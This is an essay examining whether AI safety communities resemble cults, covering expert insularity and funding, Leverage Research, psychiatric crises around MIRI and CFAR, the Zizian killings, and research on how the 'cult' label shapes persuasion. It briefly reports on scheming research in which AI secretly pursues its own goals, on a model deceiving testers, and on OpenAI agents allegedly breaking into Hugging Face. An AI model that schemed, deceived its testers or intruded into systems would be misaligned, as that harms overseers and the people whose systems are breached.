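If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, forty experts provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and adding more experts with the same correlation cannot raise the total above two. Adding one equally accurate outsider with unrelated errors would raise it to about three. A legislator should therefore give less weight to a long list of signatures from people who know each other than to a short list from people who don't.

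The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured r for AI safety. Agreement alone does not reveal r, which is the correlation between people's errors. Astronomers, for example, agree about the date of the next eclipse because they are all right. Measuring r would require a series of questions with known answers, which rules out predictions of extinction. The formula applies equally to sceptics. Investors who dismiss the danger also read one another's posts and own shares in the same companies.

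### Outsiders and open splits

AI safety includes far more people than the Berkeley network. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search ending in November 2023. Most dealt with practical engineering problems, such as noisy data, deliberate attacks on a model and the safe control of robots and other agents. This is good evidence that the whole field is not an offshoot of LessWrong. It is a weaker defence of the Berkeley researchers against the charge of insularity, because the search terms caught many engineers who are not concerned with extinction. The least common of the eight types of risk was "undesirable behaviour", which includes the worry that dominates the forums, whether an AI would accept correction from people.

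Governments now employ safety researchers whose salaries do not depend on Coefficient, and some of them have been severe critics. In 2025 a team led by Christopher Summerfield of Britain's AI Security Institute argued that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, risked repeating old mistakes. The team takes the risk of scheming seriously, but it observed that a small, overlapping group of authors from a "tight-knit community" had written most of the alarming papers, and it warned of groupthink. State employment does not guarantee independence, however, as Christiano's move from the Alignment Research Center to the American government shows.

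Geoffrey Hinton is perhaps the most important outsider. He has said that he changed his mind in early 2023 after comparing digital computers with brains. Many copies of one AI model can study different material and then combine what they have learned almost at once, whereas people have to explain things to each other in sentences. Hinton concluded that machines might soon surpass people. His reasoning does not obviously draw on Yudkowsky's. Hinton had some exposure to the community's ideas, since his former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, but his opinion adds more than another rationalist's would.

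Members and allies of these communities also attack one another in public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It objected that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that in February the company had dropped its promises to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, and included the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

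This is more striking because the target, Anthropic, employs many of the field's leading researchers, and its shares may pay for much of the field's future work. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center for AI Safety in earlier years. A day after the statement appeared, AI Frontiers, a magazine the centre launched, published Connor Williams's essay *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), which argued that the movement had grown too close to the companies and urged humanists to take the lead. A group that controlled its members through money and friendship would have prevented such criticism, or at least punished it.

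The split is weaker evidence that safety researchers think independently about the danger itself, because most of those on both sides agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They disagree about whether a careful company should build it. Pinker has long been sceptical of predictions of AI doom and presumably signed for other reasons.

### Other small fields

Summerfield's team draws an apt comparison with ape-language research in the 1970s, when a few groups taught sign language to apes, grew attached to them, and reported that the animals could form sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects, then studied his videotapes. In 1979 he and his colleagues concluded that their chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly been copying his teachers' signs. The researchers had been sincere, but they had spent years interpreting ambiguous gestures among people who hoped for the same result.

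A case in climate science ended differently. In 2006 the statistician Edward Wegman told the US Congress that at least 43 researchers who study past temperatures had written papers with Michael Mann, whose graph showed a sharp recent rise. Wegman argued that studies supporting Mann might therefore not be independent. The network was close, but other teams with more data and different methods later confirmed that recent warming is exceptional.

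The insularity of AI safety's forums and friendships looks less peculiar beside that of mainstream biology. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that after 452 eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published much less in the affected subfields, while papers by people who had never worked with the deceased scientists increased by 8.6 per cent. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader and the leader's friends.

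Insular scientists were wrong about apes and right about the climate, so insularity alone is weak evidence of whether a claim is true. Videotapes and new temperature records settled those disputes, and AI safety researchers can produce comparable evidence for some of their claims. If they report that a model deceived its testers, another laboratory with access to the model can repeat the experiment, but no laboratory can test an estimated 20 per cent chance of extinction this way.

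### Where the charge holds

Financial insularity is the best documented, and it reaches well beyond Berkeley because Coefficient also funds university research, training programmes and journalism. Social insularity clearly exists in the Bay Area, though nobody knows its extent. Intellectual insularity varies most, from forum writers, who can be very isolated, to conference authors, who appear only moderately so.

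The friendships, marriages and clusters of co-authors resemble those of other small fields, but the funding is harder to excuse. Many specialities have one dominant funder, but it is usually a government agency with no shares in the companies under study. Medicine is a closer comparison, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. Medical journals require authors to disclose such payments, and regulators inspect the data because they consider disclosure insufficient. AI safety has some good examples of disclosure, including the 2017 notice about OpenAI, but no regulator routinely checks its results.

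Insularity therefore most weakens claims that rest on expert agreement, such as a median p(doom) or an open letter. It matters less for a published experiment that outsiders can repeat. A legislator who hears the same warning from METR, Redwood and a Coefficient grant officer should treat them as partly one source and ask whether anyone without ties to them has found the same thing.

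## Groups that became coercive or violent

The most serious version of the cult charge is that these communities have produced groups that hurt people, since unusual beliefs, deference and a closed circle of friends can all be harmless. A high-control group is one that controls members' work, relationships, access to information and ability to leave to a harmful degree, whatever its beliefs. At least one of the groups partly fit this definition. Another was too loosely organised to fit it easily, but prosecutors have linked its associates to several killings.

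### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to study the human mind and use the results to improve the world. It was close to the rationalists and the effective altruists, and it organised the EA Summit conferences and a fellowship for promising young people. Oliver Habryka, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism in the 2010s, has said that Leverage at one point had its people in the Centre's top two posts. The Centre now discusses the relationship on a web page about its mistakes.

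Leverage's research began with Connection Theory, an account of how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. According to Asterisk, members drew charts of their minds and practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. They could mistake a passing mood for a fact this way, and someone might leave a partner over a moment's irritation. When the theory proved incomplete, researchers took up touch-based therapies and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Many later took the occult more literally, and rival factions eventually used rituals against each other. Even routine decisions, such as whose turn it was to fetch the groceries, required working around colleagues' beliefs about magic.

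Zoe Curzi, a former member, described this life publicly in October 2021. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, quotes Curzi at length in her response, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). Curzi wrote that the plan for saving the world depended on "highly moldable young people" turning themselves into Elon Musks. Trainers did deep psychological work, known as debugging, on people they also lived with or whose funding they decided. Superiors debugged subordinates, never the reverse. A supervisor told Curzi in confidence that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant.

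Leaving was hard for practical and emotional reasons. Leverage supplied its researchers with housing, meals, transport and therapy, and handled their mail, so some felt helpless after they left. Those who left signed an informal agreement not to speak badly of the organisation. Curzi reported symptoms of trauma, and wrote that it took years to trust her own judgement again and that fear of the response had helped keep her silent.

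Anders had already dissolved the original organisation in 2019, and one former member gives him more credit for that than for almost anything else he did. After Curzi's post, he published a letter expressing sympathy for people who had suffered there and promising support and more openness about the past.

Asterisk's interviewees support much of Curzi's picture, but they don't blame any one person. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep to panic attacks from her own sessions. Conditions varied widely between research groups, and some stayed fairly normal to the end. The groups kept their work secret from one another, so the saner ones could not restrain the others. Parts of Leverage therefore fit the definition of a high-control group well, although nobody seems to have designed them that way.

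### The two Berkeley institutes around 2017

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and attended Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) events. When a commentator claimed that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented what happened at Leverage, Taylor replied that most of it had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

This account includes Taylor's own psychotic break in October 2017, which came after she tried to fix several psychological problems at once, partly with psychedelic drugs. She believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, then two weeks in a halfway house. She knew of at least three other people in the institutes' immediate circle who had gone into psychiatric institutions, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time. Another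 person, who had attended several CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker, hijacked her car and went to jail.

Taylor alleges that the atmosphere at the institutes contributed to these crises. Leaders had come to expect human-level AI sooner, and MIRI grew so secretive that researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on. Taylor doubted the early dates, but colleagues discouraged her from publishing her own estimate, saying that open discussion might bring the technology sooner. She suggests it is unsurprising that someone who had been told for over a year that a blog post could destroy the world began to fear that her thoughts could. At CFAR, she writes, senior people debugged junior ones much as at Leverage, and Anna Salamon, who headed the institute, did a lot of the debugging.

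MIRI's secrecy is documented, since it announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default. How much harm the secrecy did is harder to establish. Taylor herself rejects the idea that the main problem was being a "cult", thinks ordinary companies often damage their employees too, and does not regret having chosen MIRI over Google.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the most detailed rebuttal. He argued that most, and perhaps all, of the people who became ill had been involved with the Zizians or with a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI. He said Vassar's circle taught that society, including MIRI and CFAR, was corrupt and traumatising, and encouraged people to free themselves through difficult conversations and psychedelic drugs. He thought MIRI had been right to treat talk of demons as a sign that someone needed a doctor. He admitted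 that he lacked hard evidence for some of this.

Vassar disputed this. After they spoke, Alexander added a note saying both men accepted that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network. Some of those affected had been influenced by Vassar, but he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly contributed through his ideas, which Vassar denied.

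Taylor reasonably replied that Alexander was crediting one man with the power to derange people by talking to them, sometimes at second hand, which was not far from what Leverage had believed about demons. Alexander conceded that the resemblance was awkward, but thought that anyone who believes in cults has to accept some influence of this kind. Salamon and MIRI's Nate Soares corrected other details, and Taylor added their corrections to the post. Neither side could compare the institutes with similar workplaces, so there is much better evidence for the cluster than for what caused it.

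### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the effective altruists and rationalists. In 2017 she began recruiting people for the Rationalist Fleet, a project to escape the area's rents by living on boats, including an old tugboat they sailed down from Alaska. An anonymous rationalist coined the name "Zizians" in a post warning others about her associates. They do not call themselves that, and they deny having a clear leader or even being a group.

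LaSota's group combined anarchism, transhumanism and a strict veganism that treated eating meat as a grave crime. LaSota taught that the two hemispheres of a brain can have different genders and conflicting values. The group tried to put one hemisphere to sleep at a time, which in practice meant going without sleep. Taylor links two suicides to this circle and to its members' harsh moral scrutiny of themselves.

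The Zizians' view of threats started from timeless decision theory, the proposal of Yudkowsky's that Roko had used for the basilisk. If a blackmailer can predict that a victim will refuse, the threat gains him nothing, so it is safer to be the kind of person who never gives in. Asterisk reports that the Zizians turned this into a rule to always escalate when threatened. The rule does not follow, because refusing to pay a blackmailer is different from attacking one. A policy of escalation also deters only people who know about it, and a landlord asking for rent is unlikely to know that his tenants have one.

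CFAR broke with LaSota well before anyone was killed. Salamon had tried to keep her out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs and behaviour, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota. She and her friends accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women and misusing donors' money. In 2019 four of them, some in robes and masks, protested at a CFAR retreat in rural California. Police arrested the four, wrongly believing they were armed.

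Some of the group later moved into trailers and box trucks on Curtis Lind's land in Vallejo, California. Lind sued them for unpaid rent. The deaths linked to the group began there in November 2022.

| Date and place | Who died | What happened, or what prosecutors allege | The case in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, Vallejo | Emma Borhanian, an associate of LaSota | Lind, aged 80, said several people stabbed him and ran a sword through him. He shot two of them, killing Borhanian | Two alleged attackers face a murder charge over Borhanian's death, on the theory that they provoked Lind's self-defence. Trial due in January 2027 |
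| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Someone shot the couple in their home | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, faces murder charges. She has denied killing them |
| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | An attacker stabbed him to death before he could testify about 2022 | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge |
| 20 January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate | A shootout followed a traffic stop. Prosecutors say Teresa Youngblut fired at Maland | Youngblut pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors seek the death penalty |

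The usual total of six deaths includes two associates of the group, Borhanian and Bauckholt. Lind shot Borhanian, and Bauckholt died in the exchange of fire with the Border Patrol. Associates of the group are suspected of killing the other four people.

The prosecutions are moving slowly. Keays (2026) reports in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* that the Pennsylvania prosecutor was "very certain" that Michelle Zajko was in the house and arranged her parents' deaths. But he did not know who her accomplices were and said someone else might have pulled the trigger. In a letter to the media the year before, Zajko had written, "I didn't murder my parents."

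In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyer complained in July 2026 that he had received little evidence after waiting 18 months, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). He feared that officers might delete material from their personal phones. At a September hearing, the first in more than a year, the judge said she would now supervise the sharing of evidence. She also told the two sides to agree on a schedule for pretrial motions and set another hearing for 23 November, according to Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026).

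LaSota faked her death in a boating accident in August 2022 and has been in custody since February 2025. She is charged in federal court in Maryland with possessing guns while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. The case does not concern any of the killings. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that she would act as her own lawyer. In March 2026 a judge agreed to have her competence to stand trial evaluated, after she accused a judge of belonging to a crime ring.

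### Why some groups go wrong and most do not

In Asterisk, Ozy Brennan tries to explain how such groups form, starting with who joins them. Most members of the dysfunctional groups were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were especially likely to join. A promise to remake one's mind appeals most to people with serious problems, who are also the least able to leave if it goes badly. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that one person can thrive in a group where another suffers, largely because the first feels secure enough to push back.

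Many academics treat a coercive group's beliefs as rationalisations, and think the control comes from threats, lost sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the beliefs themselves caused the harm. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even by unusual or rule-breaking methods. A person with both virtues who believes a false theory will act on it. Brennan's best example is Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog. If so, she could not have deprived him of sleep or friends.

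High stakes make this worse. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon may see no point in being a nurse or a novelist, but most people lack the skills for AI safety research. Some attach themselves to any project that might help, or spend years trying to repair their own minds so they can be useful. Almost any sacrifice can then look reasonable. Brent Dill, whom Asterisk describes as an alleged rapist, led Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. He convinced some people that he would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, and that curing him was therefore worth any amount of their time or money.

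The stakes and isolation reinforce each other. People who think outsiders don't understand the danger have a reason to stop listening to them, which leaves nobody to point out mistakes. Dill used isolation deliberately. If one follower objected to his behaviour and only one of the four others sided with Dill, he sent that supporter to talk to the objector. Leverage's staff became isolated mostly out of convenience, because sharing a house saved money. Other rationalists also expected them to justify themselves at parties, so they went to fewer. Members of several groups, shut in together, analysed each other's motives for hours. One interviewee remembered ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let one's comrades down.

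Most rationalists read the same essays and came to no harm. Brennan attributes this to activities that brought them into contact with the outside world. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he believed the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. But the house encouraged practical skills, and its residents played games about judging probabilities instead of analyzing one another. Blume now works as a programmer and gives to charity. CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped the ones that did not seem to help.

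The differences within Leverage are the best evidence for this account. The group that developed a cryptocurrency stayed more functional than the groups whose members debugged each other all day, although they all had the same founder and culture. But steadier people may have chosen to work on the cryptocurrency. Brennan also had no comparison group and knew many of the interviewees personally.

The account is weakest on the Zizians. Brennan admits that anything said about their inner life is speculative, but is "unequivocal" that their theory of threats caused the violence. No trial has established that. Prosecutors allege that Lind was murdered because he was about to testify, which is a much more ordinary motive.

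### Threats and an attack in the name of stopping AI

Stop AI, a small protest group that split from the larger campaign PauseAI, uses non-violent civil disobedience against AI companies. In November 2025 its members said Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, had assaulted a colleague who refused to give him access to the group's money. He had also renounced non-violence, and they feared he would buy a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed.

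Kirchner's colleagues kept the money from him, warned the police and, by their account, expelled him, though at least one critic thinks he resigned. They strongly disavowed his actions. Remmelt Ellen, a member of Stop AI who had also co-founded the Dutch effective altruism organisation, publicly opposed violence. Reporting a founder to the police within days is nearly the opposite of what people expect from a cult. The group has limited ties to effective altruism. A former president of the movement's Belgian branch gave $578 to a 2024 appeal that raised $9,111.

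In April 2026, an attacker hit the San Francisco home of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a Molotov cocktail. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry insiders who blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

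Lehane had an interest in saying so, since political committees backed by OpenAI and Meta use the same word to oppose AI regulation. A post about a book also doesn't show that the book caused the attack, because many people read it without attacking anyone. But Lehane's interest is not a reason to dismiss the argument. An unstable reader who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone on Earth could conclude that attacking their staff is self-defence. Some campaigners also seek alarm for its own sake. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and that it then reached 10 million views.

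In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce an international ban. He opposes private violence, and one can support states using force to uphold laws without supporting vigilantes, but a frightened reader may miss the distinction. Advocates who say that everyone will die therefore have a particular duty to say what people should not do about it. Brennan similarly recommends that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", rules against certain acts that hold however good the argument for breaking them seems.

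### How unusual is the violence?

A few terrible cases in a community of thousands prove little unless we know how many to expect in any group of that size. Americans commit roughly six homicides per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a community of N people would commit about N × 10 × 6/100,000 homicides over ten years.

| People counted as the community | Expected killings in ten years | Killings of which Zizian associates are suspected |
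|---|---|---|
| 500, the Berkeley core | 0.3 | 4 |
| 5,000, a wider circle of regulars | 3 | 4 |
| 50,000, occasional readers included | 30 | 4 |

Whether the community's rate of killings is unusually high depends almost entirely on whom one counts. Counting only the Berkeley core gives about 13 times the normal rate, while including occasional readers gives an unusually low one. Both figures are weak evidence. Programmers with degrees kill far less often than the average American, so the expected numbers are too high. But the four killings are closer to a single event than to four, because suspicion for all of them falls on one small circle.

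Nobody has the figures to compare how often coercive groups form in different communities. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, but no one has made the same count for start-ups, yoga studios or Burning Man camps. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are dysfunctional in more interesting ways than other people, but no more dysfunctional overall.

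The base-rate defence is weaker for the breakdowns around MIRI and CFAR. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, so a circle of 300 people would have roughly one case every twelve years on average. Young adults and users of psychedelics have a higher risk, and some of the hospital stays Taylor counted may not have involved a new psychosis. But several cases in about two years are hard to explain by chance. The circle may have attracted vulnerable people, made them worse, or both.

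Defenders also point out that the Zizians were outcasts. CFAR had excluded LaSota, a rationalist had warned the public about her circle, and the Zizians regarded both institutes as enemies. This is strong evidence that no rationalist institution directed or condoned the violence, but weaker evidence that the community had no influence. LaSota found her ideas and many of her associates there, and Bauckholt became interested in the community after a CFAR event in 2019. In a long statement dictated from jail and addressed to Yudkowsky, Snyder said he had once been Yudkowsky's follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

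The warnings protected people who might have joined, but they may also have done harm, because shunning a group deepens the isolation of those already inside. Brennan advises people to stay in touch with friends in a group that is going wrong and not to make them defend it. This is sensible advice for a group like Leverage in 2017, but it is harder to follow when members arrive at a retreat wearing masks.

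The Zizians therefore probably would not have formed without the community, since the group's members would hardly have met or learned that theory of threats otherwise. But the community was nowhere near enough to produce the group by itself. Other movements with very high stakes have the same problem. Opponents of abortion who regard it as mass murder almost never use violence, but a few have, and they have killed at least eleven people in the United States since 1993. Most people do not hold every opponent of abortion responsible for those murders, but they do expect the movement's leaders to condemn the killings.

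### What the three tests say about coercion and violence

Parts of Leverage were clearly coercive, and Black Lotus was too, according to the available testimony. MIRI and CFAR had secrecy and heavy social pressure, but former colleagues still disagree about whether these amounted to more than that. The people suspected of murder are a handful whom the community had already shut out. These findings do not describe ordinary effective altruists or government scientists.

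A small violent fringe is not unusual among movements that believe the stakes are enormous, and Stop AI dealt with its own dangerous member better than many groups would have. Leverage compares badly even with demanding start-ups, because it ran both therapy and housing for its employees, which start-ups rarely do.

A stabbing in Vallejo is not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. But if MIRI's staff discouraged a researcher who doubted the early dates from publishing her estimate, outsiders in those years saw a more uniform set of forecasts than the researchers held.

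## How the word "cult" changes a listener's judgement

Most people who hear that a warning about AI comes from a cult have never heard of Leverage Research and don't know who funds research in Berkeley, so they have only the word "cult" and its associations to go on.

The word "cult" could lower a speaker's credibility in three steps. First, listeners think of a stereotype, usually a manipulative leader with followers who cannot think for themselves. Second, they infer a motive from the stereotype, so a researcher who says AI is dangerous seems to be reciting doctrine or recruiting. Third, listeners who think they know why the researcher said it may not ask whether it is true. Any of these steps can fail, and people sometimes distrust a speaker but still like the proposal. Psychologists have good evidence for the stereotype and the effect of motives, but much less for the effect on policy.

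### What people associate with the word

Jeffrey Pfeifer's experiment, *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992), gave all its subjects the same description of a young man who joins a group and is indoctrinated. Some read that the group was the Moonies, a nickname for the Unification Church, while others read that it was the Marines or the Catholic Church. The name significantly changed how they rated the group's techniques and the young man. Most of what the subjects knew about cults had reached them indirectly. This may be why few people think of West Point when they read a list of cult characteristics, though it has many of them.

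Pfeifer changed the name of the group, however, and subjects may have known other things about the Moonies. Someone who had read that the church's founder went to prison for tax offences had some reason to judge the same techniques more harshly. Paul Olson's Nebraska survey, *The public perception of "cults" and "new religious movements"* (2006), compared the words themselves and found that people viewed "cult" more negatively than "new religious movement" or "new Christian church".

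Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *‘Cult’ rhetoric in the twenty-first century*, report similar results from a 2021 survey with more than 2,000 responses. Most respondents knew the words "cult" and "brainwashing" and disliked both. They found the scholarly alternatives more neutral but less familiar. One person defined a new religious movement as "literally the same as a Cult", so a polite synonym does not always help. Respondents came through social media, so the survey is a poor guide to how common each view is.

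People can also react to the category without knowing the group. When researchers added an invented cult to a list of real movements, one in ten Washington, DC, residents claimed to have heard of it. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, argues that "brainwashing" works similarly. People use the word for influence they disapprove of, so it stigmatises a group mainly by connotation, regardless of what has been established about the group's methods.

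### Attacks on motives and attacks on competence

A listener can dislike a group and still believe what it says. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) directly measured how belief in a claim changes after an ad hominem attack, which targets the speaker instead of the argument. The researchers gave 439 American college students 12 scientific claims, each attributed to a named scientist, along with 12 others meant to hide the purpose of the study. The claims were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have a firm opinion. One was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.

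Each student saw six of the claims alone and six followed by a sentence of criticism, a different kind each time. Students rated the truth of each claim on a six-point scale. Barnes and colleagues compared the ratings of criticised claims with the average rating of the same claims shown alone. They repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states, whose average age was 48.

| What the added sentence alleged | Students: shift in points (effect size) | Adults: shift in points (effect size) |
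|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 (0.44) | −0.57 (0.39) |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | −0.70 (0.51) | −0.67 (0.50) |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 (0.58) | −0.93 (0.65) |
| The researcher was a paid consultant to the product's maker | −0.59 (0.41) | −0.83 (0.58) |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 (0.05) | −0.07 (0.06) |
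| Colleagues thought the researcher sloppy | −0.15 (0.11) | −0.12 (0.08) |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the average shift divided by the standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect. The first four attacks all worked, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Telling readers about a consultancy did about as much damage as telling them about fraud or a real flaw in the study. Invented data did no more harm than a flawed study, perhaps because there was little trust left to lose. The two attacks on competence had no detectable effect. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people care more about a scientist's honesty and good intentions than about ability.

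If these results carry over to AI, the harm done by "cult" depends on what listeners take it to mean. If they hear "these people are odd and a bit deluded", the word attacks competence, which may achieve little. An attack on motives, such as "these people are manipulating you for their billionaire donors", may do more damage. Critics who write about funding may therefore do more harm than those who write about group houses, and they also have the better evidence. But human extinction is a very different subject from a foot powder, and many people already have opinions about AI. Barnes and his co-authors have asked for replications with different materials and methods.

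A warning about bias can also weaken an argument that people have not yet heard. In a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans in the winter of 2025–26, some participants read that ChatGPT might be biased and then had a short conversation with it. The strongest warning made the conversation 28 per cent less persuasive.

Listeners object less to an insult when it sounds like a fair question. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* reviews two experiments in which people rated, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable a speaker's reply was. They rated abuse as less unreasonable when the speaker presented it as doubt about an opponent's authority. "Why should Congress take advice from a cult?" similarly combines an insult with a reasonable question about an adviser's authority.

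### Disliking activists and rejecting their causes

The experiments most relevant to policy are about activists. *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues, 2013) reports five studies of feminists and environmentalists, whom participants tended to see as militant and eccentric. In one comparison, quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*, participants were less willing to adopt greener habits when the person recommending them was a "typical" environmentalist than when it was an "atypical" one or someone with no such description. They also avoided associating with typical environmentalists, which suggests that they feared being seen as one of them. A member of Congress who privately worries about AI might hesitate to sponsor a bill for the same reason, even if they accept the evidence.

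People judge a movement by its conduct as well as by stereotypes. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg et al., 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to the psychology site Psyciencia, 3,399 people took part. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. Feinberg and colleagues concluded that observers thought the protest immoral, so they felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and withdrew support. In five of the six experiments, support for the movement's central cause also fell.

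A later study by Nylund and colleagues complicates that last result. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), the study found that extreme climate protests reduced support for the movement but increased people's concern about the climate. If the same is true of AI, an unpopular messenger could raise the public's concern while losing influence over what governments do about it.

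People can also doubt a source without turning against the policy it discusses. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,861 people read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Those who saw a label saying that AI had written the article thought it less accurate, but they supported the policy about as much as the others did. Many readers presumably had a view of basic income that did not depend on who wrote the article. Support for a bill requiring safety tests may likewise survive doubts about its backers, because people can like the bill for their own reasons. A forecast that AI will kill everyone is more vulnerable to such doubts, since most people can judge it only by the forecaster.

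### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

One common accusation is that people talk about extinction to draw attention from the harm AI does now. It is hard to test whether anyone intends this, but not whether such talk has that effect on an audience. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would not differ.

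Reading about existential threats raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and a less certain 0.12 in the third. In every group, people thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones.

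In the second study, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.051). The larger third study found a slight, statistically insignificant rise. The three studies therefore show no consistent sign that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms.

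This is good evidence of what readers worry about immediately after seeing headlines, but not of what happens where attention is scarce, such as in a legislative calendar or a foundation's budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't settle whether agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention are affected. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that critics also have to show what caused the shift in attention. ChatGPT's success, for example, could explain both the investment boom and the louder warnings. Critics who say that concern about extinction has taken money from research on discrimination could still be right, but they would need budget data to show it.

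### Whom people believe about AI

Research on messengers has only just begun. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports tests that the research firm Engagious ran in the summer of 2026, in which focus groups turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Participants who had dismissed the danger as conjecture now found it plausible, and many were horrified.

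The firm changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction, and did not assign participants to scripts at random. The results therefore do not establish that describing an incident is more persuasive than citing a famous name. The three men are also poor stand-ins for AI safety researchers. Their companies build the technology, and most American voters do not trust the heads of such companies to act in society's interest, as Will Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*. The more important finding for policy is that participants in the July round supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so advocates of such measures may not need the public to believe their warnings about extinction.

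Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme they tried, while jobs, relationships and mental health worked better. They varied the theme but not the speaker, so the result can't show whether extinction is a weak theme or has unpopular spokespeople.

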